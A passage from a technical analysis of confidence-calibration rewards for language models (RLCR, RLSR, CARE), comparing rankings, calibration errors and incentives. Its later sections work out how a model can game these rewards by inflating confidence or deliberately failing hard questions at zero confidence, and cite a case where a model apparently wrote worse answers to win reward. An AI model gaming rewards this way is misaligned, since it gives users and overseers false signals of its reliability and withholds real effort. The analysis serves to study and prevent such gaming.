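The cause follows from their approximate formula for the advantage. In these experiments, all rollouts for a question are scored against the same outcome. When their stated probabilities lie close together, the standard deviation of their rewards is proportional to the slope of the score, so dividing by it cancels the slope. A "yes" then pushes the probability up as hard as a "no" pushes it down. If p is the true chance of a "yes", the average push is proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which moves the stated probability toward 1 whenever p is above one half. *AlphaBet*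 (2026), which trains models to forecast events, extends the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. It finds that honest probabilities remain the target only if the standard deviation is the same for every outcome.

This is the damage that Rodriguez and Rohrbach describe, but it comes from the division, not the per-answer score. The division can't explain RLCR's weak ranking, because Damani and colleagues left it out.

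### What limited models do

A better version of the claim starts by recognising that models are limited. Suppose a third of a model's answers have a q of 0.99, a third 0.8 and a third 0.4, but the model can state only two confidences. It has to give two neighbouring groups the same confidence. The table shows how each choice affects the Brier score and AURC in a very large pool, calculated from their formulas.

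| Groups that share a confidence | Brier score | AURC | Coverage at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 9.2% | 33% |
| 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.143 | 13.6% | 0% |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.163 | 12.7% | 33% |

The Brier score favours merging the top two groups, because their probabilities are closer together, while AURC favours keeping the most reliable answers separate. A user who tolerates 5% errors gets no answers if the groups are merged and a third of the answers if they are kept separate. So when a model cannot state every probability accurately, the two rewards can favour different orders, and the ranking reward can serve strict users better.

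Rodriguez and Rohrbach's tests of CARE with some rewards removed suggest that this matters in practice. AURC on mathematics was 12.1% without the Brier score and 19.3% without the coverage rewards, at similar accuracy. However, the comparison puts the Brier score at a disadvantage, because it had only a fifth of the weight of correctness, whereas RLCR weights the two equally.

Other results suggest that per-answer scores can produce a good order when training goes well. In Rodriguez and Rohrbach's tests on mathematics, the separate classifier, which was trained with the logarithmic score on one answer at a time, had an AURC of 12.8%, close to CARE's 12.5% and much better than RLCR's 19.3%. On other kinds of questions, it did worse than CARE, with an AURC of 45.2% compared with 37.7%.

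Damani and colleagues first trained a model on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, had written the analysis of possible mistakes, then applied RLCR as usual. With the same reward, AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78, although accuracy on other kinds of questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The order RLCR usually produces is evidently well short of the best its reward allows.

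### A scale that nothing holds in place

A pure ranking reward has the opposite weakness. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can inflate them all without losing reward. In the example with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the model could state 0.99, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.92. Its average confidence would be 0.96 and its average accuracy 0.6, but its RLSR reward would be the same as with honest confidences. Under RLCR, the inflation would lower the average expected reward by 0.18.

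RLSR's reward neither favours nor corrects inflating all the numbers together. The scale therefore depends on the model's behaviour before training and on chance during training. Luo and colleagues measured the following calibration errors for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | Correctness only | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
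| HotpotQA | Other kinds | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Mathematics | Other kinds | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

RLSR was always less well calibrated than RLCR on average, but always better calibrated than the untrained model. Learning to assign lower confidence to wrong answers reduces overconfidence even when calibration is not the aim.

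RLCR's advantage can also reverse when the questions change. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the models trained on HotpotQA had errors of 0.40 with RLCR and 0.14 with RLSR. RLCR's AURC was only 0.08, so most of its answers were right and the error must come mainly from too little confidence. The RLCR model had probably learned a confidence scale suited to the harder HotpotQA questions.

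A free scale does more harm when some errors are worse than others. For example, an answer about a drug dose might have a q of 0.95 and a trivia answer a q of 0.9. If a right answer counts as a gain of 1, a wrong dose as a loss of 100 and a wrong trivia answer as a loss of 1, the expected values are −4.05 for the dose and 0.8 for the trivia answer. The user should therefore accept the trivia answer first, even though it is less likely to be right. A user can do this calculation with honest probabilities but not with the order alone. *UtilityBench* proves that the loss from ranking by correctness alone has no upper limit as one error becomes worse.

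The correction that Rodriguez and Rohrbach apply after training changes only the scale. It replaces each confidence c with

σ(a × ln(c/(1 − c)) + b),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. They fitted a and b, keeping a positive. For test questions of the kind used in training, the table sets the calibration error after this correction beside AUROC and the Brier score.

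| Trained on | Method | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | RLCR | 0.68 | 0.087 | 0.166 |
| Mathematics | CARE | 0.84 | 0.125 | 0.148 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.79 | 0.019 | 0.098 |
| HotpotQA | CARE | 0.81 | 0.080 | 0.098 |

On mathematics, CARE has the worse calibration error but the better Brier score, because its refinement is better, meaning its scores separate right answers from wrong ones more effectively. This supports training for order first, since a later correction can improve the scale but cannot add information about which answers are right. A two-parameter correction can shift and stretch the scale but cannot fit every curve, so some calibration error remains.

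### Opposite results for RLSR and RLCR

Luo and colleagues found that RLSR ranks answers better than RLCR. Rodriguez and Rohrbach put the RLSR reward into their own training program and found the reverse. Both teams used Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives AURC in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Luo: RLCR | Luo: RLSR | Rodriguez: RLCR | Rodriguez: RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 51 | 44 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
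| HotpotQA | Other kinds | 46 | 41 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 26 | 24 | 19.3 | 21.7 |
| Mathematics | Other kinds | 47 | 45 | 38.7 | 51.0 |

Luo and colleagues' result isn't explained by chance in the wording of answers. They repeated the HotpotQA test with five random seeds and slightly varied wording. AURC averaged 0.509 for RLCR and 0.478 for RLSR, with standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.006. But the seeds seem to have changed only the sampled answers, not the training, so a second training run might give a different result. Rodriguez and Rohrbach give no error bars.

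The two papers used different sets of HotpotQA questions. Luo and colleagues averaged results from ordinary HotpotQA and HotpotQA-Modified, where many questions lack some of the texts needed to answer them. The other paper tested only ordinary questions. Nearly all of RLSR's advantage came from HotpotQA-Modified, where AURC was 0.55 for RLCR and 0.44 for RLSR. On ordinary questions, AURC was 0.46 for RLCR and 0.44 for RLSR.

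The marking also differed. Luo and colleagues counted a HotpotQA answer as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly, while Rodriguez and Rohrbach had a language model judge it. The RLCR model that Damani and colleagues released was right 62.1% of the time by exact match and 86.1% according to the judge. In Luo and colleagues' results on four other sets of questions, RLSR's lead was 0.04 with one judge and 0.01 with another.

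Training may matter most. Luo and colleagues used the smallest possible version of LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. They compared RLCR and RLSR fairly, with identical training settings, but neither model became very accurate. On ordinary HotpotQA questions, their RLCR model was right on 53.6% of the half it was most confident about, and their RLSR model on 59.2%. The released RLCR model was right on 62.1% of *all* its answers under the same marking. Even in random order, those answers would have an expected AURC of about 0.38, better than either of Luo and colleagues' models. Their experiment therefore shows RLSR ahead at a level of accuracy well below what RLCR can reach.

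Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained all the parameters and compared RLSR with the released RLCR model, which is a stronger baseline. However, they ran RLSR with the same learning rate as the other methods, which may not suit it. Part of their result also reflects accuracy rather than order. After training on mathematics, RLSR was right 43.9% of the time on other kinds of questions and RLCR 56.6%, and this gap accounts for the whole difference in AURC. On the kinds of questions used in training, the two were almost equally accurate, so RLCR's lower AURC there reflects a better order.

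The result also depends on where the confidence comes from. When Luo and colleagues replaced the stated confidence with the average log-probability of the response, RLSR and RLCR tied on HotpotQA at 0.47. When they used agreement among several sampled answers instead, RLCR reached 0.42, a model trained only on correctness reached 0.37, and RLSR reached 0.35.

None of this contradicts the proof, which concerns a model that has fully optimized its reward. The two papers also don't establish that either reward gives a better order in practice, because the marking and the training method affected AURC more than the choice between RLSR and RLCR. A convincing test would train all the parameters under both rewards, tune the learning rate for each, repeat the training several times and compare the models on the same questions with the same marking.

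## Whether answers in a pool compete with one another

Ranking answers by their success probabilities gives the best expected AURC for the whole pool. But RLSR rewards each rollout separately, and a confidence that raises one rollout's reward can lower the pool's total, so training may move the model away from the best order.

### One answer's gain and the pool's loss

Under RLSR, an answer with success probability q has an expected reward of (2q − 1) × rank weight. If q is above one half, a higher rank always raises this reward, even when it moves a better answer down.

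In an example pool of four answers, the most confident answer has a success probability of 0.9 and the second most confident has 0.6. First place has a weight of 2.083 and second place has 1.083. The table shows the expected rewards before and after the second answer's confidence rises above the first's.

| | Answer with q = 0.6 | Answer with q = 0.9 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.217 (second place) | 1.667 (first place) | 1.883 |
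| After | 0.417 (first place) | 0.867 (second place) | 1.283 |
| Change | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

The other two answers keep their places, so the pool's total also falls by 0.6, which raises the expected AURC by 7.5 percentage points.

The same calculation works anywhere in the list. Suppose an answer with success probability q moves up from place j + 1 to place j, counted from the top, and overtakes an answer with success probability p. Their weights change by 1/j in opposite directions, so

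change in the answer's own expected reward = (2q − 1)/j
change in the pool's expected total = 2(q − p)/j.

The first is positive whenever q is above one half, and the second only when q is above p. These formulas follow from the published reward, although Luo and colleagues do not derive them.

Weak answers conflict in a similar way, because a lower place gives them a higher expected reward. Suppose an answer with a success probability of 0.4 is third of four and one with 0.2 is last. If they swap places, the better answer gains 0.07 and the other loses 0.2, so the pool loses 0.13.

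### When each confidence maximizes its own reward

Suppose a separate decision-maker chose each answer's confidence and cared only about that answer's expected reward. Raising a confidence never lowers its rank weight, so each decision-maker would do best to choose a confidence of 1 if the answer's q is above one half and 0 if it is below.

The next table applies this to four answers. In the honest order, each answer has its own place. In the other case, the first three tie at a confidence of 1, so each gets the average weight of the top three places, 1.25.

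| Success probability | Expected reward in the honest order | Expected reward with confidences of 1, 1, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Total | 2.07 | 1.60 |

The two middling answers gain and the best one loses, and expected AURC rises from 24.2% to 30.0%. A user who tolerates an expected error rate of 20% could accept two answers in the honest order but none after the change, because the three tied answers have an expected error rate of 26.7%.

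The tie is also stable. If just the answer with a success probability of 0.6 went back to a lower confidence, it would rank third and its expected reward would fall from 0.25 to 0.12. The best answer cannot break the tie with a higher confidence, because the scale ends at 1.

With its threshold fixed, CARE's coverage reward also favours a confidence of 1 or 0, but not because the answers compete. Raising the confidence in one answer does not reduce the others' rewards, and the pool's total reward is also highest when every confidence is 1 or 0. The harm comes afterwards, when no threshold can separate the answers tied at the same confidence.

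CARE's Brier score pulls confidence back towards the success probability q, but too weakly to keep the confidences of the best answers distinct. If all seven thresholds were at 0.5, the two rewards combined would be highest in expectation at a confidence of 0.63 for an answer with a success probability of 0.6, at 0.83 for one with 0.7, and at 1 for any answer with 0.75 or more. Stricter thresholds would leave more room to distinguish the best answers, but strict users need distinctions in exactly this range.

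### Whether one model can compete with itself

One objection is that the same model writes all these answers. If it exaggerates its confidence in the weaker ones, it loses reward on the stronger ones, so one might expect training to discourage the exaggeration.

GRPO compares a rollout's reward only with the average reward for the same question, so it doesn't account for how much the rollout lowered the rewards of answers to other questions.

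In a large pool where half the answers have a success probability and stated confidence of 0.9, and the other half have 0.6 for both, the RLSR formula gives the upper half an average rank weight of 1.69 and the lower half 0.31. Raising the stated confidence of one weaker answer to 0.9 increases its expected reward from 0.06 to 0.34. That answer then earns a higher reward on average than the other rollouts for the same question, so training reinforces the higher stated confidence.

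Once all the weaker answers state 0.9, every answer has a weight of 1 and the average reward across the pool has fallen from 0.71 to 0.50. Yet each weaker answer raised its own expected reward by at least 0.2 when it switched to 0.9. The reward for each stronger answer fell from 1.35 to 0.80, but all the rollouts for the same strong question lost about the same amount, so subtracting the question's average removes this shared loss.

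So sharing parameters does not remove the conflict. But the conflict may take a long time to harm the rankings, because the upward push on confidence is stronger for better answers. An extra unit of rank weight is worth 0.8 to an answer with a success probability of 0.9 and only 0.2 to one with 0.6. If the better answers' confidence rises faster, the order stays correct until they reach the top of the scale and the others catch up. A training run may end before that happens, which would explain why Luo and colleagues report good rankings despite the bad incentive.

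### What trained models do

Some evidence fits the prediction that confidences pile up. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach reran RLSR, C@5 was zero on both HotpotQA and mathematics. The table gives coverage at looser tolerances on Big-Math-Digits. CAR-WeightedBrier, another per-answer reward, is a variant of RLCR that keeps a gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers.

| Risk tolerance | RLSR | RLCR | CAR-WeightedBrier | CARE |
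|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 58.4% |
| 15% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 74.2% |
| 20% | 83.7% | 68.3% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 25% | 85.6% | 81.4% | 85.3% | 94.8% |
| 30% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

With RLSR, coverage jumps from 0% to 83.7% between two neighbouring tolerances. The paper does not report how many different confidences this model gave, but the jump suggests that it used only a few and gave one of the highest to a large share of its answers.

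The two per-answer rewards show almost the same jump. Rivalry can't explain it in their case, because they give no benefit for overtaking another answer. RLCR produced only round numbers, and Rodriguez and Rohrbach found that the other per-answer methods, including the one by Wu and colleagues, added only a few values such as 0.85 and 0.95.

Models reuse a few confidence values even before anyone trains their confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models still clustered near the top. Dai and Wang suspect that the models tend to give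 numbers that are common in their training text.

Other researchers also found, on different tasks, that models state only a few distinct confidences. In a study of machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), two models could state any confidence between 0 and 1 but used only multiples of 0.1. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3-32B classified short texts as positive or negative. It stated only eight different confidences, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.

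Merdjanovska and colleagues also showed that the model had finer information than it wrote down. Before a model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to each possible digit. The researchers averaged the digits, weighted by these probabilities, which turned the eight values into 630. To reach 98% accuracy, a user had to reject 39.7% of the answers when using the stated confidences, but only 28.1% when using the averaged ones.

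Few distinct values are therefore weak evidence that answers compete. If they do compete, their confidences should gather at 1 and 0, but the results of Luo and colleagues are evidence against this. Their RLSR model was right at least 57% of the time on the medical exam questions. To reach that accuracy, at least 14% of the answers must have had a success probability above one half, and all of those should have had a confidence of 1. Only 3% did. However, the model had never trained on medical questions, so this shows only that the exaggeration did not carry over fully to a new subject.

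RLSR's average confidences on HotpotQA cannot settle this question, because a model that stated only confidences of 0 and 1 could produce the same averages. A better test would be to follow the same questions through training and check whether answers with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 end up with the same confidence.

Even if habit causes the ties, RLSR does little to break them. Tied answers share the average weight, so an answer with q above one half loses reward if its confidence drops below the tie. AUROC also gives half credit for ties. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, the probability that a right answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. Under this measure, a model that always states 1.0 scores zero instead of 0.5.

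### How CARE keeps confidences apart

CARE directly discourages ties through its entropy and uniqueness rewards, which are smaller for a confidence that many other answers share. Game theorists call this effect congestion, because a choice becomes less attractive as more players make it.

The entropy reward is much stronger than the incentive to state a confidence of 1. Suppose the coverage thresholds are at 0.5 and many answers have a stated confidence of 1.0, but one answer with a success probability of 0.9 has a stated confidence of 0.98. By the published formulas, that answer loses 0.016 in expected coverage reward. If no other answer in the pool of 384 falls in the same bin, it gains about 1.55, roughly a hundred times as much, in entropy reward, which has the same total weight as the coverage reward.

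The coverage reward can then influence which answers stay near the top. An answer with a success probability of 0.6 loses only 0.004 from the same move, a quarter of what the better answer loses. This may be why the two kinds of reward work better together than apart. The entropy reward limits how many answers can share a high confidence, and the coverage reward makes high confidence more rewarding for the better answers.

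Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested this by removing one reward at a time and training on mathematics.

| Version of CARE | C@5, mathematics | AURC, mathematics | C@5, other kinds | AURC, other kinds | Accuracy, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 42.4% | 12.5% | 15.9% | 37.7% | 53.6% |
| Without uniqueness | 30.2% | 13.2% | 18.5% | 33.5% | 59.7% |
| Without entropy | 20.1% | 14.7% | 13.7% | 34.3% | 60.2% |
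| Without coverage | 16.3% | 19.3% | 4.6% | 41.5% | 55.7% |

On mathematics, removing the entropy reward cut C@5 by more than half, as one would expect if that reward separates the confidences of the most confident answers. AURC rose much less, from 12.5% to 14.7%, so the ranking stayed mostly intact. The coverage reward did not push all confidences to 0 or 1 in versions that kept at least one of the two variety rewards. No version removed both, so it is unknown how far confidences would collapse under the coverage reward without them.

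The variety rewards also have drawbacks. On other kinds of questions, AURC improved when either one was removed, mainly because accuracy was higher. The entropy reward conflicts with calibration. It is highest when confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, which would make their average 0.5, but the model answered 73% of the mathematics questions correctly.

More confidence values do not necessarily carry more information. Relative to their accuracy, all the models Dai and Wang tested separated right from wrong answers better on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale. There is no reason to give two equally reliable answers different confidences, but the variety rewards encourage models to do so.

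### Rewarding the contribution to the pool

A more direct remedy is to reward each rollout for what it adds to the pool. Researchers who train teams of cooperating agents have long faced the same problem. If every agent receives the team's total reward, the agents' incentives don't conflict, but the reward hardly shows what each agent's action contributed. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) notes that each agent's training signal then becomes very noisy, especially in large teams.

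Sharing the total would not work with GRPO, because all 32 rollouts for a question would receive the same reward, and after subtracting their average, each would have an advantage of zero. *Poly-EPO* (2026) gives every answer in a set equal credit for the set's reward, but it compares that reward with a baseline for whole sets. *SPIRAL* (2026) comes closer to individual credit by forming many subsets of the sampled answers and crediting each answer with the average value of the subsets that contain it. Both methods use sets of answers to one question, so a pool that covers many questions would need a different design.

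The standard solution for teams is the difference reward, which *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes as the team's reward minus what the team would have received if the agent had taken some default action. Because the subtracted term does not depend on what the agent did, any action that raises the agent's difference reward also raises the team's reward.

For RLSR, the natural default is a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which goes to the bottom of the list. Working out the difference from the published rank weights gives a simple rule, which Luo and colleagues do not propose. With N answers in the pool and places counted from the top:

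- A right answer earns 2/(k − 1) for each wrong answer at a lower place k, plus 2/N.
- A wrong answer loses 2/(k − 1) for each right answer at a lower place k.

When four answers are ranked right, wrong, wrong, right, the first earns 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 and the last earns 0.5. Each wrong answer loses 0.67 because one right answer, in fourth place, ranks below it.

This reward removes the incentive to overtake better answers. When the answer with a success probability of 0.6 moves ahead of the one with 0.9, its expected reward now falls by 0.6, the same amount as the pool's total. The reward also breaks the tie in the earlier example with confidences of 1, 1, 1 and 0. If the answer with a success probability of 0.6 lowers its confidence slightly, its expected reward rises by 0.27, whereas under RLSR it would fall by 0.13.

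Game theorists call a situation like this a potential game, meaning that each player's gain from changing their own choice matches the change in one quantity common to all players. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) explains that this property helps some learning algorithms reach a stable outcome, but only in special cases. The property would not determine the scale of the confidences, since the rule depends only on their order.

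Rodriguez and Rohrbach's complaint about ORCE, the method by Li and colleagues, applies to rewards of this kind. They say that rewarding each confidence by its marginal contribution to the rank correlation, as their adaptation of ORCE did, dilutes the signal. On Big-Math-Digits, the model trained with this adaptation had zero coverage at every tolerance up to 25%.

But a small contribution is a problem only if it is also small compared with the noise, and subtracting the default removes most of the noise. Suppose each of 1,536 answers is independently right half the time. The pool's total RLSR reward then has a standard deviation of about 55, while one answer in the middle of the list changes the total by 1.4 when it is right instead of wrong. Under the difference reward, luck in the other answers adds a standard deviation of at most 1.3 to an answer's reward, and about 0.03 for an answer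 in the middle.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that, in general, subtracting a term unaffected by the agent's own action leaves the average training signal unchanged and, under certain conditions, makes it less noisy. Difference rewards, which use this kind of subtraction, often require a new simulation for every agent, but a ranking only requires recalculating a sum.

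The correlation reward may also have done poorly because the model reported only a few round confidence values, as happens under other rewards. Coverage stayed at zero and then jumped to 100%, which looks like the same problem. CARE included variety rewards to prevent this, and its C@5 fell by more than half without the entropy reward. Neither research group trained a model on marginal contributions to AURC, so whether the better incentive would produce a better ranking remains untested.

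A simpler alternative compares answers in pairs. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes a model unless its confidence in the better of two responses to the same question exceeds its confidence in the worse one by a set margin. Once the gap reaches that margin, the penalty is zero, so raising the confidence further brings no benefit. This limits exaggeration, but it compares only responses to the same question. A user who applies one confidence threshold to many questions also needs the model to rank answers to different questions correctly.

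## Whether the model gains by giving up on hard questions

If answers are ranked by confidence, a model can misstate its confidence to move them up or down. Because training also changes the answers themselves, a model can also improve the ranking by making its wrong answers easier to recognize. It could do this by getting questions wrong on purpose, since deliberate errors are the easiest to recognize.

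### How failure improves a ranking

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is sure to get five right and states a high confidence for those. It has a 0.4 probability of getting each of the other five right, and it states the same low confidence for all of them. On average, it gets two of these five right. The table compares that outcome with deliberately failing all five hard questions while stating the same confidences.

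| Measure | Trying | Failing on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.857 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.1063 | 0.1772 |
| Lowest possible AURC at that accuracy | 0.0647 | 0.1772 |
| Excess AURC | 0.0416 | 0 |
| Coverage at 5% risk | 50% | 50% |
| Coverage at 30% risk | 100% | 50% |

When the model tries, its answers form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15 pairs and ties in the other 6. Ties count as half, so AUROC is 18/21. When the model fails on purpose, every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. A model trained on AUROC alone would therefore gain by giving up.

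Plain AURC gets worse because it counts the two extra errors. Excess AURC, which subtracts the best value possible at the same accuracy, falls to zero because the subtraction removes the penalty for those errors. This makes excess AURC useful for comparing finished models but dangerous as a reward. Luo and colleagues describe their goal as bringing a model closer to an ideal order at its own accuracy, but they train on plain AURC, which is safer.

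A user who tolerates a 5% error rate loses nothing in this example, since the hard questions go to a person either way, but a user who tolerates 30% loses half the coverage. A model that stops trying on hard questions also stops learning to solve them, which the table doesn't show.

An early attempt to train confidence ran into this problem. Tao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When to Trust LLMs*, first trained a reward model to prefer good responses with high confidence and bad responses with low confidence over the opposite combinations. When they used it to train Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, calibration improved but accuracy fell. They suspect that the model took a shortcut by writing worse responses and stating lower confidence.

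Their second design compares responses in pairs. It multiplies the difference in confidence by the difference in quality, and each response earns the sum over its pairs. If one response has quality 1 and confidence 0.9 and another has quality 0 and confidence 0.1, each earns 0.8. If the second response improved to quality 1 at the same confidence, both would earn nothing. Tao and colleagues therefore added a separate reward for quality. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often draw out common misconceptions, then stayed within a percentage point of the untrained model's for three of four models. For the fourth, Zephyr 7B, it fell from 42.1% to 37.0%.

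### How much RLSR pays for trying

RLSR, the AURC-based reward, always gives a right answer a higher reward than a wrong one with the same confidence. The difference is twice the answer's rank weight, which can be very small. In the pool of 1,536 answers that Luo and colleagues use, the weight is 1/1,536 for the lowest-ranked answer and about 7.9 for the highest. Raising an answer's success probability from 0 to 0.4 therefore adds 6.3 to its expected reward if it is ranked first, but only 0.0005 if it is ranked last.

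That ratio compares the two most extreme answers. In a large pool, the average weight is about 3.3 in the most confident tenth and 0.05 in the least confident tenth, which is still a ratio of more than 60.

Contestants who are far behind give up because effort rarely changes who wins. Under RLSR, effort still affects whether the answer is right, but a right answer near the bottom of the ranking earns almost no extra reward.

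Per-answer rewards can also have low stakes. RLCR's reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty, so at confidence c a right answer gets 2c more than a wrong one, and this difference, the stake, is zero when c is 0. But if confidence is honest, an answer with a 0.4 chance of being right always has a stake of 0.8. Under RLSR, the stake for the same answer depends on the rest of the pool, and it is close to zero if nearly all the other answers are better.

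The ten-question example can be scaled up to 1,536 answers. Half are certain to be right, and the other half, the hard ones, all have the same low confidence and a 0.4 probability of being right. The table gives the expected RLSR reward for one hard answer, calculated from the published formula.

| Confidence of the hard answer | Trying | Failing on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the other hard answers | −0.061 | −0.307 |
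| Lower than every other answer | −0.0001 | −0.0007 |

The model gains by lowering its confidence. Once its answer is the only one with the lowest confidence, giving up earns almost the same reward as trying. Giving up at the lowest confidence even earns more than trying at the confidence the other answers share, so training could reinforce a response that gives up and says so over one that makes a serious attempt. The best policy is still to try and to state the lowest confidence, but its advantage over giving up is about 0.0005, which would be hard to detect in the noise of training.

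However, this effect limits itself. If all the hard answers move to a confidence of 0, they tie again and share an average weight of 0.31. Trying is then worth 0.25 more than failing. The incentive to try almost disappears only for answers with few others ranked with them at the bottom.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would cancel a question's rank weight when all 32 rollouts share it, so a hard question ranked at the bottom would produce as strong a training signal as one at the top. When Luo and colleagues tried it, AURC on HotpotQA was 0.46, slightly worse than the 0.44 without it, but they did not report whether the model answered more of the hard questions correctly. The division is a poor remedy because it can also push confidences to extremes.

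### Why CARE can reward failure

CARE, which rewards each answer for being on the correct side of a confidence threshold, carries a more direct risk. Rodriguez and Rohrbach warn in an appendix that the balance between the accuracy reward and the confidence rewards matters. They write that if a developer raises the coverage rewards carelessly, the model can learn "to give terrible answers with confidence 0". They give no figures, but their formula shows why it can happen.

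The size of the coverage reward is the squared distance between the stated confidence and the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, a right answer earns at most 0.2² = 0.04, when the stated confidence is 1. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0.8² = 0.64, which is 16 times as much.

Suppose the model states a confidence of 0, and write τ for the threshold. A wrong answer then earns τ² and a right one loses τ², so failing on purpose raises the coverage reward by 2τ². It also forfeits the accuracy reward. Leaving the other rewards aside, deliberate failure pays when

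2τ² × coverage weight > accuracy weight.

With seven tolerances, the average of the seven squared thresholds replaces τ². The condition does not depend on the success probability, because that probability scales the gain and the loss equally.

When an answer is more likely right than wrong, the model does better by stating a confidence of 1. The next table includes this option, with an accuracy weight of 1 and a threshold of 0.8. On each attempt, the model states whichever confidence earns more.

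| Coverage weight | Deliberate failure | Attempt with q = 0.4 | Attempt with q = 0.6 | Attempt with q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.96 |

With equal weights, the model does better by giving up on any question it has less than about a 63% chance of getting right and trying the rest. With double the coverage weight, it does better by giving up even on questions it would get right 90% of the time.

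The incentive to give up on hard questions grows as the ranking improves, because the threshold rises. In the ten-question example, suppose the model states a confidence of 1 for the easy questions and 0 for the hard ones. The threshold is then 1 at all seven of CARE's tolerances, so the five right answers to the easy questions earn no coverage reward. If the model tries on the hard questions, its three wrong answers earn 1 each and its two right ones lose 1 each, for a total of 1. If it gives up and gets all five wrong, the total is 5.

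Under the published weights, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.1 for coverage (the first row of the table), the model does not gain by giving up. Even at a threshold of 1, failing at a confidence of 0 gains only 0.2 in coverage reward. The Brier score, weighted at 0.1, adds another 0.1, because a confidence of 0 is a perfect forecast for a wrong answer. The total gain is at most 0.3, less than the 0.5 the model loses in accuracy reward. The rewards for varied confidence do not affect this comparison because they do not depend on correctness.

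The margin is not large, though. With a threshold of 1 and the Brier score included, the model would start to gain from failing deliberately if a developer doubled the coverage weight to 0.2. A developer who wants stronger selective prediction might easily make that change.

### Accuracy after training

If these incentives had a large effect, accuracy should be lower after training with a ranking reward. The table gives the accuracies Rodriguez and Rohrbach measured for Qwen2.5-7B.

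| Trained on | Tested on | Correctness only | RLCR | RLSR | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 70.3% | 73.1% | 72.7% | 73.1% |
| Mathematics | Other kinds | 49.5% | 56.6% | 43.9% | 53.6% |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 87.7% | 86.1% | 86.6% | 87.6% |
| HotpotQA | Other kinds | 53.9% | 56.2% | 58.8% | 58.0% |

On the kinds of questions used in training, neither ranking reward lowered accuracy by more than about a percentage point compared with correctness-only training, and both raised it on mathematics. When the researchers removed CARE's confidence rewards one at a time, its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 72.3% and 73.9%. It was 72.4% without the coverage rewards, so at their published weight these rewards did not reduce accuracy on mathematics.

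The exception is the drop in RLSR's accuracy on other kinds of questions after mathematics training. Deliberate failure could explain it but probably doesn't. A model that gave up on the hard questions in a test set would probably give those answers low confidence, so its ranking would be good. This model's AURC was 51.0%, only a little better than the 56.1% expected from a random order. The model may instead have forgotten other subjects while it trained on mathematics, which is how Luo and colleagues explain a loss in some of their runs. After HotpotQA training, RLSR had the highest accuracy of the four on other kinds of questions, so the drop is not a consistent effect of the reward.

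In Luo and colleagues' own tests, RLSR's error rate at full coverage was typically about the same as that of correctness-only training and RLCR, or slightly higher. One would expect this from a reward that puts little weight on the least confident answers, but it could also be chance.

These averages could still hide a drop in accuracy on the hardest questions. Tan and colleagues found such a drop under some per-answer rewards when they split their results by difficulty, but neither paper on ranking rewards reports that split. A better check would compare accuracy on hard questions between a model trained with ranking rewards and one trained only on correctness, and count how often each model refuses or gives an empty answer.

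### Paying for correctness separately

The simplest way to discourage a model from giving up on hard questions is to add a reward for every right answer, whatever its confidence. CARE does this, but RLSR adds only a reward for using the required format, which doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

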